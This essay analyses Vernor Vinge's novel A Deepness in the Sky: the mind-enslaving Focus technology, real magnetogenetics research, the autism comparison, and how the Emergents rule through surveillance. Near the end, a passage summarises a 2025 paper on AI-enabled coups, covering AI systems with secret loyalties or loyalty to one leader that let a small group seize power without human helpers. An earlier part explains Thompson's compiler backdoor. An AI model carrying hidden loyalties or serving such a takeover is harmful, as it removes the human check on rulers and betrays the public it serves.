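When the Qeng Ho need a job done, they search an archive for a program that can do it. The Emergents take a person who can already do the job and use a disease to make sure they never want to do anything else.

The plague that the Emergents tamed to make Focus possible left traces in their language. Muir noticed that their swear words include "pus" and "pestilence". The novel implies that the plague caused their dark age. Muir worked out from the novel's dates that Focus had been in wide use for at least half a century when Nau's fleet set out.

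The Emergents use mindrot both to attack people and to Focus them. An attack only requires many people to fall ill at the same time, as the Qeng Ho did after the banquet. It still works if they recover a week later. Focus requires an infection that stays in the brain for years without killing the patient. According to Elisabeth Carey, a reader in Muir's thread, a large share of the Qeng Ho fell ill and then threw off the virus completely, so the Emergents could never Focus them. The Emergents had seen this resistance before, but never in so many people.

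### Infection, tuning and upkeep

For Focus, the Emergents use a variant of the virus that technicians can control from outside the skull with a device like a hospital MRI scanner. The device acts on biological molecules that a magnet weakly attracts (paramagnetic) or weakly repels (diamagnetic). This makes the virus release neurotoxins, chemicals that poison nerve cells, in parts of the brain that the technician chooses.

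The technicians keep adjusting the infection until the person is obsessed with a single specialty. Walton, in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, calls this tuning and gives automation, piloting and translation as examples of specialties. The toxins presumably produce the obsession by suppressing whatever competes with the specialty for the person's attention.

A Focused person who cares only about verbs still has to stop work when told to. Muir wrote that it is easy to add a secondary Focus on obedience. David M. Jones, another reader, asked whether obedience came with the infection or whether the Podmasters added it for their own convenience. Carey replied that even a kind owner would have to add some, because the Focused will not look after themselves and must at least obey whoever feeds them. Lydia Nickerson was not sure that the technicians could instil loyalty, or that they needed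 to. People who want only to work are easy to manipulate. Trixia also secretly helps the Spiders against her owners, which a reliable Focus on obedience ought to have prevented.

Focus must be maintained after tuning. Tony Zbaraschuk noted that this depends on advanced scanners, so Focus would not survive the next dark age. The Focused also need minders. A reader called EdLincoln recalled a technician in the novel who was proud that only a quarter of his charges had injured their hands. Nickerson guessed that keeping the Focused healthy would take one ordinary person to look after each of them; the Emergents use fewer because they accept the losses.

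Some of these losses come from runaways, in which technicians lose control of the infection. Muir thought that better care would prevent them. Zbaraschuk disagreed, because runaways seemed to start partly when Focused people went off on different tangents or quarrelled about the meaning of their work. If he is right, the infection responds to what the patient is thinking, so a technician cannot make it safe just by adjusting the scanner. Muir suggested limiting contact between the Focused. That might help, but it would make it harder for a team of translators to compare notes.

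### What the person loses and keeps

The Focused lose interest in everything outside their specialty, including the people they loved. Muir wrote that a Focused mother would let her child starve while she worked on her program. In the novel, Qiwi's father, Ali Lin, is a Focused gardener who no longer treats her as his daughter. She can reach him only by remarking on his work at exactly the right moment. When a disaster destroys his park and threatens everyone's lives, he starts planning a different kind of garden.

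Focused people also stop taking care of themselves. At best they can barely manage to eat, and most would soon die of neglect without a minder.

Focused people keep their expertise and can add to it. Trixia was a linguist before the Emergents infected her, and she learned the Spiders' language afterwards.

This is why the Emergents train people first. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a person usually becomes an expert through higher education and then undergoes a managed infection that not everyone survives. Neurotoxins can remove distractions but cannot teach grammar or engineering. Zbaraschuk thought Focus let people use their full ability but did not raise its limit. Muir added that the best results seemed to come from people who were already good at their work and absorbed in it.

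The Emergents therefore depend on the ordinary life that Focus destroys. Somebody has to spend years raising and schooling each future expert. The ambush spared the Emergents that wait because they captured people the Qeng Ho had already trained.

### Coming out of Focus

DeFocusing is difficult and does not always work. According to Muir, patients can lose their memories, suffer damage to their personalities or die. The Emergents seldom try it. Wim Lewis, another reader, suspected that the Emergents would have had better results if they had not regarded the Focused as expendable. The ending offers some support for this, since Reynolt says she has become much better at deFocusing by the time she gets to Trixia. But readers never learn her success rate, and Nickerson warned against estimating it from the few characters they meet, most of whom come out well.

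Trixia's case shows why Focus is so hard to undo. Matthew Hunter quoted Reynolt explaining that the structures in Trixia's brain are very deep. If Reynolt removed them completely, Trixia would lose knowledge she had gained and probably "her born language talent", which she had before she met the Emergents. Focus has apparently become so entangled with this talent that Reynolt cannot remove one without the other. Reynolt's early promise to Ezr that Trixia's Focus was reversible was at best half true.

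Removing the infection would not undo the years spent under it either. Hunter distinguished the chemistry of Focus from the experience of it, and doubted that anyone could reverse the effects of the experience without doing something equally invasive. Nickerson pointed out that people normally come to terms with their lives gradually, as things happen, whereas the Focused return with years of feeling to catch up on, in a world that has changed. Nickerson wondered whether Trixia stayed partly Focused because she did not want to face this.

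### Could magnets really do this?

Since the novel came out, biologists have tried to control nerve cells with magnets and engineered genes, an approach called magnetogenetics. Finding the right place in the brain is the easier part, since an MRI scanner already distinguishes locations by making its magnetic field slightly stronger on one side of the head than on the other. Making a molecule there respond is much harder, because magnets barely affect most biological material.

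In 2016 Wheeler and colleagues reported that they had controlled neurons in zebrafish and mice with a magnet. They had attached ferritin, a protein that stores iron, to an ion channel, a gate in the cell's membrane that can make a neuron fire when it opens. Later that year the neuroscientist Markus Meister argued in *Physical limits to magnetogenetics* that the magnet could not be pulling the gate open. The pull on a particle is

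F = ξ × B × (dB/dx)

Here ξ measures how easily the particle becomes magnetic, B is the strength of the field, and dB/dx is how steeply the field changes with position. For ferritin, ξ is about 2.4 × 10⁻²² joules per tesla squared. In a field of 0.05 tesla that changes by 7 tesla per metre, the pull is about 8 × 10⁻²³ newtons. Even a sensitive channel needs something like 10⁻¹³ newtons, so the pull is roughly a billion times too weak.

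Meister examined three prominent claims about magnetism in living things and found that the proposed mechanisms were too weak by factors of between a hundred thousand and ten billion. He allowed that the effects might be real but have some other cause. In 2020, however, three groups that tested Wheeler's channel reported that they could not get neurons to respond to a magnet.

Manufactured particles work better because they are far more magnetic than ferritin. In 2017 Munshi and colleagues used an alternating field to heat such particles on neurons they had made heat-sensitive. The mice walked, turned in circles or froze, depending on which part of the brain the team stimulated, for about as long as the field was on. In 2024 Choi and colleagues used particles that twist in a rotating field and open a pressure-sensitive channel. The mice ate twice as much when the team activated one type of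 neuron in the hypothalamus, and less than half as much when it activated another. Researchers in this field often use engineered viruses to carry the channel's gene into the neurons, and in that respect their method resembles mindrot.

Drugs can also narrow a person's interests. Some treatments for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, and can unintentionally bring on compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, Weintraub and colleagues found such compulsions in 17% of those taking these drugs and 7% of the rest.

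None of this comes close to Focus. The mouse experiments put particles in one small region and briefly triggered ordinary behaviors such as walking and eating. Nobody has used magnets to keep an animal's interests fixed for years, let alone to choose what a person cares about. Besides better magnets, a technician would need to know which cells in Trixia's brain support her feelings for Ezr and which support her interest in language, and the same cells may well do both.

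### Is Focus a kind of autism?

SF Encyclopedia describes Focus as "a kind of induced autism" that turns its victims into compulsive workers. Readers have made the same connection since 1999, when EdLincoln compared the Focused to autistic savants, people with one extraordinary skill. A commenter on Walton's essay, who knew both conditions through loved ones, saw Focus as a visceral take on stroke and autism. A commenter on Brown's review called the Focused caricatures of how some people view autism.

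The novel encourages the comparison without using the word. Thomas Womack quoted a passage near the end of the book that calls a Focused person "not too different from certain rare types that have always existed". The passage defends the Focused, because the same sentence states that they are still human beings.

Still, Focus is an injury, unlike autism. Autistic people develop that way from early childhood, so nobody has taken an earlier self from them. Trixia had grown up, chosen a profession and become close to Ezr before the Emergents infected her and took much of that life away. Many autistic people have intense interests, but these are their own and often give them great pleasure. They also love other people, look for company and refuse to do what they don't want to do. The Focused resemble autistic people only if one reduces autism to obsession and a lack of feeling.

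Equating Focus with autism is unfair to autistic people and too kind to the Emergents. If Focus were autism, deFocusing would be a cure for autism, and autistic people would be victims in need of rescue. The Emergents would merely have changed Trixia from one normal sort of person into another.

Stroke is a closer comparison in one way, since it injures a working brain and its effects depend on where the damage occurs. But a stroke is an accident and doctors try to help the patient recover, whereas the Emergents choose where to damage the brain and have technicians prevent recovery.

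## What can the Focused do, and where do they fail?

The Emergents decide where to damage a brain according to the work they want from it. Focused people translate, write software, fly spacecraft, watch the captive Qeng Ho and design parks. One of them probably painted the banquet hall's landscapes, which looked to Ezr like the work of a single artist.

### People inside the software

Brown writes that the Emergents use the Focused "as simply another layer of their automated systems". Ordinary software does whatever programmers can reduce to rules. When a task needs judgment, a Focused person supplies it and goes straight on to the next case. Managers who are not Focused decide what the work is for.

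When the automation for the Qeng Ho's hydroponic filters reaches a decision it can't make, an apprentice has to put on coveralls and go down to the tanks. The Emergents would permanently assign a Focused specialist to make those decisions, so to users, the filters would seem to run themselves.

The Qeng Ho see what Focus can do before they know about it. In *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge’s A Deepness in the Sky*, the Emergents build and spin up a habitat more than two hundred metres across in less than eight days. Qiwi watches their fleet and concludes that they have some special cleverness with automation and planning.

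Damien Neil, a reader in Muir's thread, thought Vinge had found a believable way to make computers behave as they do in television science fiction, where someone makes a vague request and the computer works out what he means. The Emergents' systems can do this because a person inside them understands the request.

Brown was reminded of a photograph of women at Los Alamos, the American atomic bomb laboratory, who sat in rows with adding machines and together formed a kind of computer. Machines soon took over their arithmetic. In the Emergents' systems, machines already do the arithmetic and people do the remaining work.

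Using Focused people doesn't necessarily save labour. Lydia Nickerson pointed out that the Emergents need several Focused people and a manager to fly a craft that would normally need a pilot and a co-pilot. She also asked whether a drinks tray controlled by a Focused person was cheaper than an automatic one that made a few mistakes. Tony Zbaraschuk replied that the automatic tray was cheaper but the Focused-controlled one was better, and that a Podmaster would not care that nobody else could have one.

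The managers matter because the Focused do not weigh their task against anything else. Muir suggested setting them to feed the poor of Calcutta. Mary Kuhner, a scientist in the discussion, replied that someone obsessed with that goal would probably start by overthrowing the government of India. Muir answered that a manager could reject the plan and ask for another. The Focused do accept refusals in the novel. Reynolt, for example, just shrugs when Nau ignores her advice to shut Pham down.

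That works as long as the manager can see what is wrong with a plan. Muir also proposed, not very seriously, a Focused ethicist armed with a club to keep the others in line. A reader named Thomas objected that only deadly force would stop the ethicist from doing what they thought was right, and that Focus would not prevent them from being wrong.

### Are they superhuman?

Muir began by claiming that an ordinary chess player, once Focused, would soon be able to challenge Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov, both former world champions. Zbaraschuk found this too strong. He thought that Focus did not raise the limit of a person's ability, and called the result "very good, but not superhuman".

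Muir mostly agreed but offered a counterexample. A Focused security officer might watch a set of screens without losing concentration for sixteen hours a day, every day for a year. That is 5,840 hours, almost three times the hours of a full-time job, and no ordinary guard concentrates for his whole shift. Muir added that Pham thinks of this kind of attention to detail as inhuman when he first encounters it.

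Muir was talking about how long people can keep working at their best, and Zbaraschuk about how good their best is. Kuhner explained how the two are connected, drawing on her experience as a strong tournament chess player in the 1980s. Most games at the highest level are draws, and the decisive ones are often lost through a mistake by a tired or distracted player. A master who never lost concentration would therefore lose fewer games, even without understanding chess any better.

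Focus might also raise a player's ability in the long run. Kuhner had been spending about ten hours a week on chess. She thought she would have played better if she had spent five or six hours a day, but that she would have gone crazy. Focus removes that obstacle, at least while the player's health lasts. Zbaraschuk's limit is therefore not completely fixed, because people who can practise without getting bored will learn more.

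But Kuhner doubted that practice could supply talent. She was good at chess and its Japanese relative shogi but bad at go, and she knew many people with the opposite strengths. She was willing to bet that Focus could make any grandmaster a contender for the world championship, and a player of her own former strength a master. These would be large improvements, but still within the range of human chess.

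The Emergents' technology fits this modest estimate. In the opening chapters, Qiwi notes that their starships are less than half as fast as the Qeng Ho's and that "their bioscience was just bad". Focus has not made up for what their society never learned. It makes people superhuman at paying attention, but improves their other abilities only as far as attention helps.

A guard's job is mostly paying attention, but Matthew Hunter thought a Focused guard would stop every penknife at the front desk and still miss an intruder who used a little imagination.

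### What the obsession costs

Research depends less on attention alone, and Zbaraschuk thought a Focused researcher could easily get lost on the wrong track. Kuhner had seen a mild form of this when she reviewed scientific grant applications. Some applicants were sincerely certain that their projects would work, and she couldn't tell whether they were right. She expected Focus to suppress the doubts that normally restrain such people. An employer of the Focused couldn't tell either, because anyone who could reproduce their reasoning wouldn't need them.

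Nancy Lebovitz suggested checking the Focused by putting the same question to several of them separately and seeing whether they agree. Hunter replied that the Focused could be just as wrong as anyone else. The check would still help catch random mistakes, since people working apart are unlikely to make the same one. But they could easily share a mistake that everyone in their field makes, and the Emergents' translators and physicists work in teams anyway. As Nickerson noted, a manager who can't follow their thinking has to steer them away from dead ends.

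A society that Focuses its brightest people may also run short of new ideas. Zbaraschuk observed that new ideas often come from combining fields, which is hard for people who care about only one. A reader called Coyu saw Underhill as the opposite of the Focused, because he is interested in everything.

The Focused can still be inventive within their specialty. After losing his park, Ali Lin plans a garden that Muir considered a whole new art form. Nickerson saw only a man who could think of nothing but gardening in the middle of a disaster. Both descriptions are accurate, because Lin can adapt his gardening to new circumstances but can't turn his attention to anything else, even his own safety. Even on an ordinary day, the Focused need someone to make them eat, sleep and wash.

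They are usually poor managers too. Muir wrote that Focus could produce super-programmers but "no super-politicians", because leading people takes social skill and a broad range of abilities. The exception is Anne Reynolt, who is Focused herself and runs the whole Focused workforce.

Reynolt has to understand the work of the people she manages, see when something is going wrong and decide who should do what. She does not rely on charm. When Ezr first sees her at the banquet, she looks up and down the tables as if she were alone, and the Emergents have not seated any of their guests beside her. But the people she manages don't need charm, and most would not notice it.

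Reynolt had led people before the Emergents captured her. Elisabeth Carey argued that Reynolt kept this skill, just as Lin kept his gardening, but lost the personality that had gone with it. According to Laura Burchard, the Emergents first meant to make Reynolt a sexual slave, but then Nau's uncle Alan thought of trying to Focus her at a higher level. This was an experiment on one unusual prisoner, and Nickerson suspected that Reynolt might be unique.

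Nickerson also thought it worked because, when a specialty already includes dealing with people, some of that ability survives Focus. She thought the same was true of Trixia, whose talent for language was closely tied to how she related to others. If so, the Emergents' translators could still form relationships, and the people they spent all their time listening to were the Spiders.

### The translators and the Spiders

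Trixia and her colleagues translate Spider broadcasts so that humans can follow them, which takes more than replacing words. For example, the Spiders see a colour that humans have no name for, and Trixia calls it "plaid". Nickerson recalled that Trixia can't explain this choice, so Ezr has to defend it for her.

Reynolt complains about the quality of such translations. As Vinge told Prometheus, Ezr replies that the translators are trying to give listeners a culture they can relate to. This defence is reasonable, because a literal account of creatures that live in dark lairs and eat with their hands and maws might be accurate, but its human audience would learn little about what the Spiders feel or intend. A translator who wants to make the Spiders likeable could also use this defence.

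Walton writes in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* that the translators deliberately make the Spiders seem nicer, for their own reasons. This works on the humans in orbit, who come to identify with the Spiders, as she notes in *A Finite Future*. The Podmasters intend to take the Spiders' planet.

The translation affects the reader as well. Vinge told Prometheus that "all the Spider parts were written by one of the human characters". Readers who have followed Underhill's family for hundreds of pages learn only at the end that they have been reading a translation by someone with a stake in the story. Fantasy Literature's review, *A Deepness in the Sky by Vernor Vinge*, says this made sense of the Spider chapters but is not really comfortable with it. A 2011 blog post of the same title is more favourable, saying the device let people follow very strange creatures, whose real strangeness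 comes out in the negotiations at the end.

Meanwhile the Spiders have found the translators. According to David Eppstein, a reader in Muir's thread, the most important clue comes after Underhill debates Honored Pedure, a religious opponent, on the radio. The translators follow the debate from orbit, and a small transmission from them gets back onto the Spiders' network, where Underhill's circle notices it. From then on, the circle exchanges hidden messages with the translators and works through them against the Emergents. Underhill hides the contact behind an apparent obsession with an eccentric hobby called videomancy. Andrew Plotkin remarked that, as a result, the Spider who was interested in everything has to spend years on a single subject, for the benefit of a tiny group.

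The humans had been lurking near the planet and watching it in secret, so readers named the Spiders' secret operation the "counterlurk". Most of them missed it the first time. They later went back through the book and collected the clues:

- Underhill's students set up a microwave link and seem to be hitting a second receiver that should not be there.
- Underhill takes an interest in steganography, the art of hiding a message inside other data so that nobody suspects it exists.
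- Smith is angry when Underhill invites Hrunkner Unnerby, his companion from the raid in the dark, to see his laboratory.
- She dismisses an officer, Rachner Thract, just as he is about to reveal evidence that outsiders have tampered with the Spiders' communications.
- When Underhill wants to use his computers to bring back the victims of a crime, she tells him he can only do so much, in a voice "almost like a soldier". Bradford DeLong, commenting on Walton's essay, realized that she is giving him an order not to use Trixia.
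- Trixia's surprise at learning that she is not a machine comes ten seconds late, as Michael Brazier had already spotted in 1999.
- Nau and his staff keep worrying that the translators are getting too close to the Spiders.
- Reynolt believes that someone is interfering with the Focused.

Hunter was one of the few who expected it. He had been suspicious since Underhill's first journey through the frozen dark, when the Spider spotted a spacecraft's exhaust.

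Reynolt is right about the interference but doesn't know who is behind it. Thomas Womack, another reader, understandably but wrongly attributed it to Pham, who was also secretly working in the Emergents' systems, so each conspiracy could hide the other's traces. Zbaraschuk thought the Emergents might have noticed the Spiders if more of their people had been thinking about the problem instead of obsessing over it. Muir was less sure, because nobody was looking for such a thing.

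Readers disagreed about what the translators had done. Carey thought Trixia had formed her own plan against her masters. The translators had spent some forty years trying to understand outsiders, in contacts that the Emergents could not supervise properly, and Focus had never faced such a test. Matt Austern suggested that Trixia might not have chosen anything. The Spiders could have corrupted the translators through an unauthorized channel, which would have been easy because the translators' job was to pay attention to everything that came from the ground.

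The delayed answer about the machine fits Austern's reading, since Trixia seems to be passing on someone else's surprise. Her later behaviour fits Carey's better. Even when Reynolt offers to release her from Focus, Trixia wants to go on studying the Spiders, which suggests that she cares about them for her own reasons. Both explanations may be partly true.

On either account, the Emergents got what they had tuned her for, someone who cared about nothing except understanding the Spiders. That did not require her to want the Podmasters to win. It may even have given her a reason to want them to lose, because a nuclear war would destroy the people she lived to understand. The obedience that keeps a Focused person eating and working evidently did not make her take her owners' side.

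The owners could not easily check the translations. If a translated broadcast announced a rocket launch, they could watch for the rocket, but they had no such test for whether a speaker was as friendly as he sounded or whether the translator had left something out. A second translator would help only if she worked apart from the first, and the translators worked as a team. David M. Jones noted that Focused people on the same problem tended to invent their own shorthand, and that the translators had begun to blur the line between themselves and the Spiders. To check Trixia's work, Reynolt needed someone who understood the Spiders as well as Trixia did and was still on the Emergents' side.

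## How do the Emergents rule through Focus?

Nau cannot check his translators' work, yet he stays in control for decades while trusting very few people. He and Brughel are the only Podmasters on the expedition. Laura Burchard, a reader in Muir's thread, put the number of Focused in their charge at two thousand. Muir guessed that even at home the Podmasters made up at most one percent of the population.

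Nau first uses mindrot to take the Qeng Ho by surprise. They are prepared for treachery at the banquet, but infected guests feel well at first, so they raise no alarm and carry the virus back to their ships.

After the battle, the Emergents use the same disease to create a workforce. When Nau has the ablest captives Focused, he gains their skills and removes the people who could best organize against him. The Focused also serve as hostages. Ezr cooperates for Trixia's sake, and the Emergents hold Qiwi's father too.

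The remaining Qeng Ho live under surveillance by Focused analysts, who read what the sensors collect and don't get bored or take bribes. Suppose three hundred people are awake and one analyst can follow ten of them. The Emergents then need thirty analysts on duty around the clock, which takes ninety people working eight hours a day, or forty-five working sixteen, as in Muir's example of the Focused guard.

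Suspended animation makes surveillance even easier. Because people sleep in shifts, the analysts have fewer of them to watch at once, and a conspirator may have to wait years for a friend to wake up.

Nau controls the rest by lying to them. According to Burchard, Nau considers having Qiwi Focused, then decides he would enjoy it more if she trusted him freely. Muir was sure that Podmasters at home had Focused servants. He thought none appear on the expedition because Nau was short of people and had to keep up appearances in front of the Qeng Ho.

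### Why tyrants need helpers

In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked where a tyrant got the eyes to spy on his subjects, if not from the subjects themselves. One man can't watch or punish a whole country. He needs soldiers, clerks and informers, and he loses power if enough of them stop obeying.

East Germany shows how many people it can take to control a country without Focus. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and some 180,000 informers in a population of about 16 million, or about one for every sixty people. On the night of 9 November, a large crowd gathered at a Berlin border crossing where the Stasi officer Harald Jäger was in charge. He could not get a usable order from his superiors, so he opened the gate, whereas a Focused officer would have gone on checking passports.

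Helpers can also talk. If a secret depends on a hundred people, and each has an independent 2% chance of giving it away, the chance that it gets out is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If ninety-five of them care about nothing but their work and never talk, only the other five can betray the secret, and the risk drops to about 10%.

Focus gives the Podmasters skilled labour without the political concessions it usually requires. Vinge described those concessions in *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview with the libertarian magazine *Reason*. He thought that governments had an interest in giving "the illusion of freedom" to the millions of people who must be happy and creative for the economy to work. Those people are also more resourceful than any government, and he suggested that the illusion might have to become more like real freedom than anything before it. He also said that *A Deepness in the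 Sky* had shown how a government could use technology to create "a whole new level of tyranny". His hope for freedom depends on rulers needing people who want it, which the Focused do not.

The Podmasters still need ordinary Emergents to run the scanners and mind the Focused. Tony Zbaraschuk compared these helpers to feudal vassals. He also wondered why people who could manage the Focused needed Podmasters, when they might become a larger class of slave owners. A man like Silipan is therefore more dangerous to the Podmasters than his modest position suggests.

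### Ubiquitous law enforcement

Vinge had been thinking about automated control for years. In 1996 he gave a talk at the Computers, Freedom, and Privacy conference on a scenario he named ubiquitous law enforcement. In this scenario, a government builds its rules into the computers people use every day, so that it can notice or prevent an offence without sending an officer.

Vinge described part of this in November 1998 at a conference of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. According to a news report that 'gene (1999), in *Stay Away*, passed on to a mailing list, he warned that with very cheap chips, government would seem less invasive but might own a piece of every processor. It could, for instance, collect taxes through people's computers and leave them less room for dissent. He also credited the personal computer with making people less afraid of technology. In the 1950s and 1960s,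 only governments could own the huge machines, and people distrusted what they could not control. A government that owned part of every chip would regain that control while people still felt that the machines were theirs.

Vinge returned to the scenario in his 2005 USENIX talk. He said the hardware needed only a few more years of improvement, but the scenario also required "some spectacular (and malignant) improvements in software". He knew of no clear example in fiction, though he had hinted at the idea in *A Deepness in the Sky*. He was using it in his next novel, *Rainbows End*, to explain how secret police could beat hackers.

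The Emergents get something close to ubiquitous law enforcement without the malignant software, because Focused people interpret the data and the machines only have to collect it.

### Localizers and Pham's way in

The best machines for collecting it are the Qeng Ho's localizers, tiny devices that each have a simple processor, some sensors and a short-range transmitter. They pass messages from one to the next, so they need no cables or central station. If each could reach five metres, a message would take about forty hops to cross the Emergents' two-hundred-metre habitat. If a few localizers were lost, messages could take another route.

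In August 1999 *New Scientist* reported that engineers were already working on "smart dust", tiny networked sensors that might one day detect chemical weapons. In *Smart dust (How does Vinge do it?)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, recognized the sensors as similar to the novel's devices. He added that Vinge had "better not be that accurate about ubiquitous you-know-what", and thought that even talking about it was a bad idea.

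Vinge did not associate such devices only with tyranny. In the 2005 talk he imagined a world in which every object can identify and locate itself and communicate with nearby objects. He put this under the Singularity, the future he hoped for, rather than under ubiquitous law enforcement. The same sensors could be used in either case, depending on who can read and control them.

In the novel, the Emergents think they are the only ones who can, but Pham knows what is hidden in the code.

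A hidden way in could survive inspection even by people as thorough as the Focused. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns readable source code into something a machine can run. Thompson described one that secretly added an extra password whenever it compiled the login program, and added the same trick to any new compiler it built. An inspector could read every line of source code for the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong. A fleet with thousands of years of old software would have many more places to hide something like this.

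Once Pham is inside the network, he can use the Emergents' surveillance to learn what the guards know, and every sensor they add shows him more. If he alters the sensors' reports, the analysts will study the false reports as carefully as true ones. *Explain the ending of Deepness* (Finney, 2002) recalls that Pham finally uses his localizer network to try to stop an Emergent ship over Arachna that is about to intervene in the Spiders' war. Zbaraschuk summed up the Qeng Ho's victory as "old age and treachery wins out over youth and skill".

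### What the Podmasters cannot control

Nau has to keep a crippled fleet going for decades, and for that he needs Qeng Ho skills.

Nau can't get all the skills he needs through Focus. Some of the Qeng Ho threw off the virus, and the Focused are usually poor managers. So he has to leave some able people free, and they must be willing to work for him. Ezr's argument at the banquet, that technical people do bad work unless they cooperate wholeheartedly, still applies to them. Nau takes so much trouble over his lies because he would lose Qiwi's talent as well as her trust if she learned the truth.

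The free Qeng Ho also keep trading. Vinge told Prometheus about a speech, roughly a page long, in which Silipan argues that people who buy and sell are the lowest form of life in any society. Yet a black market grows up around him, and the Podmasters come to tolerate it within limits because it is useful. With so many sensors around, the market could hardly survive without their tolerance.

This small concession matters because people arrange trades between themselves, without orders from a Podmaster. Traders learn who keeps promises and who has something to spare, and the conquered and the conquerors get used to dealing with each other. The Podmasters can watch every exchange, but they can't stop their own followers from discovering that they like trading.

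The Podmasters cannot rely on each other either. According to Muir, Nau's uncle Alan had chosen him as heir but wanted him away until Alan died, and a voyage of more than a century would keep him away long enough. Muir also noticed that Brughel defers to Nau because Nau is cleverer and controls Reynolt, not because Nau outranks him. Much of Nau's power therefore depends on Reynolt, a Focused woman who once fought a war against his people.

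Burchard thought the only real defence against Focus was to study it until deFocusing became simple. A rebel could then release the slaves, and their owners would face "many angry enemies that know your system well". Rulers who depend on Focus therefore have good reason not to do that research. Reynolt becomes the kind of enemy Burchard had in mind, since nobody knows more about how the Emergents use the Focused.

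Muir thought the Podmasters put staying in power first and used Focus less efficiently as a result. Focus also leaves them badly informed. An ordinary servant might betray his master, but he might also report something suspicious, out of loyalty or for a reward. The Focused report what falls within their specialty, and most would not care that a rebellion was coming. Reynolt is an exception, but Nau does not always listen to her.

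Meanwhile the Spiders are working through his translators. Finney found this hard to believe, because the Focused "don't seem to have the mental scope to keep secrets". The Podmasters evidently assumed the same, and the 10% risk in the earlier calculation depends on that assumption. The assumption fails if someone outside can reach the Focused through the subject they care about.

### The argument over the novel's politics

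When the Prometheus interviewer asked whether the novel had libertarian content, Vinge laughed and said yes. He gave Silipan's speech as a dark example and said that Emergent society was based on "the antithesis of everything that is libertarian". The Qeng Ho were in the libertarian tradition, much like the merchant princes of the Polesotechnic League in Poul Anderson's science fiction.

Vinge also mentioned the Spiders, whose king has very little power to tax. They find it hard even to fight a war, because they can't raise taxes for one unless the public votes for it by a resounding majority. The king has to ask his subjects for money, and they can refuse, whereas a Podmaster like Nau takes his subjects' minds without asking.

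Some readers disliked the lesson they thought Vinge was teaching. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who commented on *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, liked the book but was annoyed by its "preachy libertarian politics". He objected to the repeated suggestion that Nau's society was the inevitable result of "redistributive liberalism", which taxes the better off to help others. Another commenter, Del, agreed. Del thought Vinge had perfectly described an aristocracy living in luxury off the work of people in squalor, then spoiled the picture by calling the system collective. Del found Nau unconvincing when Nau seemed to sincerely believe he was acting for the equal good of all.

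The economist Bradford DeLong replied that preachy libertarian politics usually gave him hives, but that he had not noticed any this time. He saw villains very like Nau and Brughel in the history of the twentieth century. Another commenter, writing from Europe, had thought of mid-century fascism, but added that communist rulers in Eastern Europe had also praised the collective while keeping country retreats with permanent servants.

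These examples are a fairly good answer to Del, since real tyrants have often talked about equality while living like lords, and some may have believed what they said. The Emergents' history is more relevant to Farrell, who objected to the idea that redistribution leads to tyranny. Their dark age seems to have begun with a plague, and Muir connected their name with "the Emergency", the regime that followed. Rulers who took control during a disaster and never gave it up could have come from the left or the right.

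The trouble may be that Vinge mainly distinguishes between people who deal with each other freely and people who are forced. A reader who thinks some compulsion is fair, such as taxes to feed the poor, will resent being put on the same side as Nau. The commenter eyelessgame wrote that libertarians "tend to confuse everything that isn't libertarian with totalitarian". He enjoyed the book anyway and thought novelists could invent social science as freely as they invented physics.

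Other readers compared the Emergents to corporations. One, Raskos, thought they sounded like modern managers and that the novel showed the world people with business degrees would create if they could. Even Stoddard and Grossberg, who admire the book as libertarians, describe the Emergents' system as a "corporate/bureaucratic hierarchy" and contrast it with the Qeng Ho's trading networks. They see the danger as centralized power, whether it belongs to a company or a state.

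A commenter called Gorbag went further and read Focus as a satire on how Western societies treat scientists and engineers, who get unlimited access to the work they love in exchange for their souls. He thought that a teacher like Vinge must have noticed his students turning into corporate drones. Gorbag had no evidence that Vinge intended this, but his reading describes the Focused well, since they are free to do their work all day but have no say in what it is for.

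### AI in place of the Focused

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could free rulers from their dependence on helpers. Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed many soldiers and officials to go along with it. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group might manage without them. The paper's particular concerns are systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and powerful AI that only a few people can use. The novel has a counterpart for each. Nau controls the Focused, the localizers have a hidden master in Pham, and only the Emergents have Focus. The novel also shows much the same loss of a human check on rulers. A commenter on the piece pointed out that someone who took power this way would have to trust the AI, because he could not easily use people to control it at the same time, and Nau is in that position with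 his translators.

Focus differs from AI in numbers and ability. Nau can Focus only people someone has already raised and trained, whereas the owner of an AI system can run as many copies as he has computers for. A rebel can also free the Focused, who may then turn on their owners. And Focus hardly takes anyone beyond the human range, while AI may go well past it. Mitchell_Porter, a commenter on LessWrong, expects anyone who takes over the world with AI to end up "dominated by their own tools", since the AI would be doing most of the thinking behind every decision. The Focused do much of Nau's thinking too, but the translators who turn against him can't take his place, and they need the Spiders, Pham and Ezr to overthrow him.

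## Why does Pham Nuwen give up Focus, and would consent change the answer?

Pham spends decades plotting against Nau, but for much of that time he hopes to keep Focus for himself. He had dreamed of a Qeng Ho empire long before he met the Emergents, and the failure of that dream forced him into exile, according to Kirkus Reviews. Focus offers him an advantage he has always wanted, Walton writes in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*.

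### Pham's argument

Vinge tells Pham's life in long flashbacks. The reasoning behind his plan goes roughly like this:

1. Civilizations on planets keep collapsing, even when sensible people run them.
2. A lasting order among the stars could prevent many of these collapses and save billions of lives.
3. Such an order needs more coordination than software can supply.
4. Focus can supply it.
5. A limited number of Focused people is a price worth paying.

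So Pham plans to take Focus from the Emergents and use it. He has seen plenty of evidence for premise 1, at Namqem and elsewhere.

Coordination is hard partly because of distance. A ruler twenty light-years away would wait forty years for an answer, so nobody could run Pham's empire from a capital. Each world would need its own officials, who would have to follow a common policy for centuries without becoming corrupt or splitting into factions. Free people are bad at this, and no software in the Slow Zone can do it for them, but Focused officials would want nothing for themselves.

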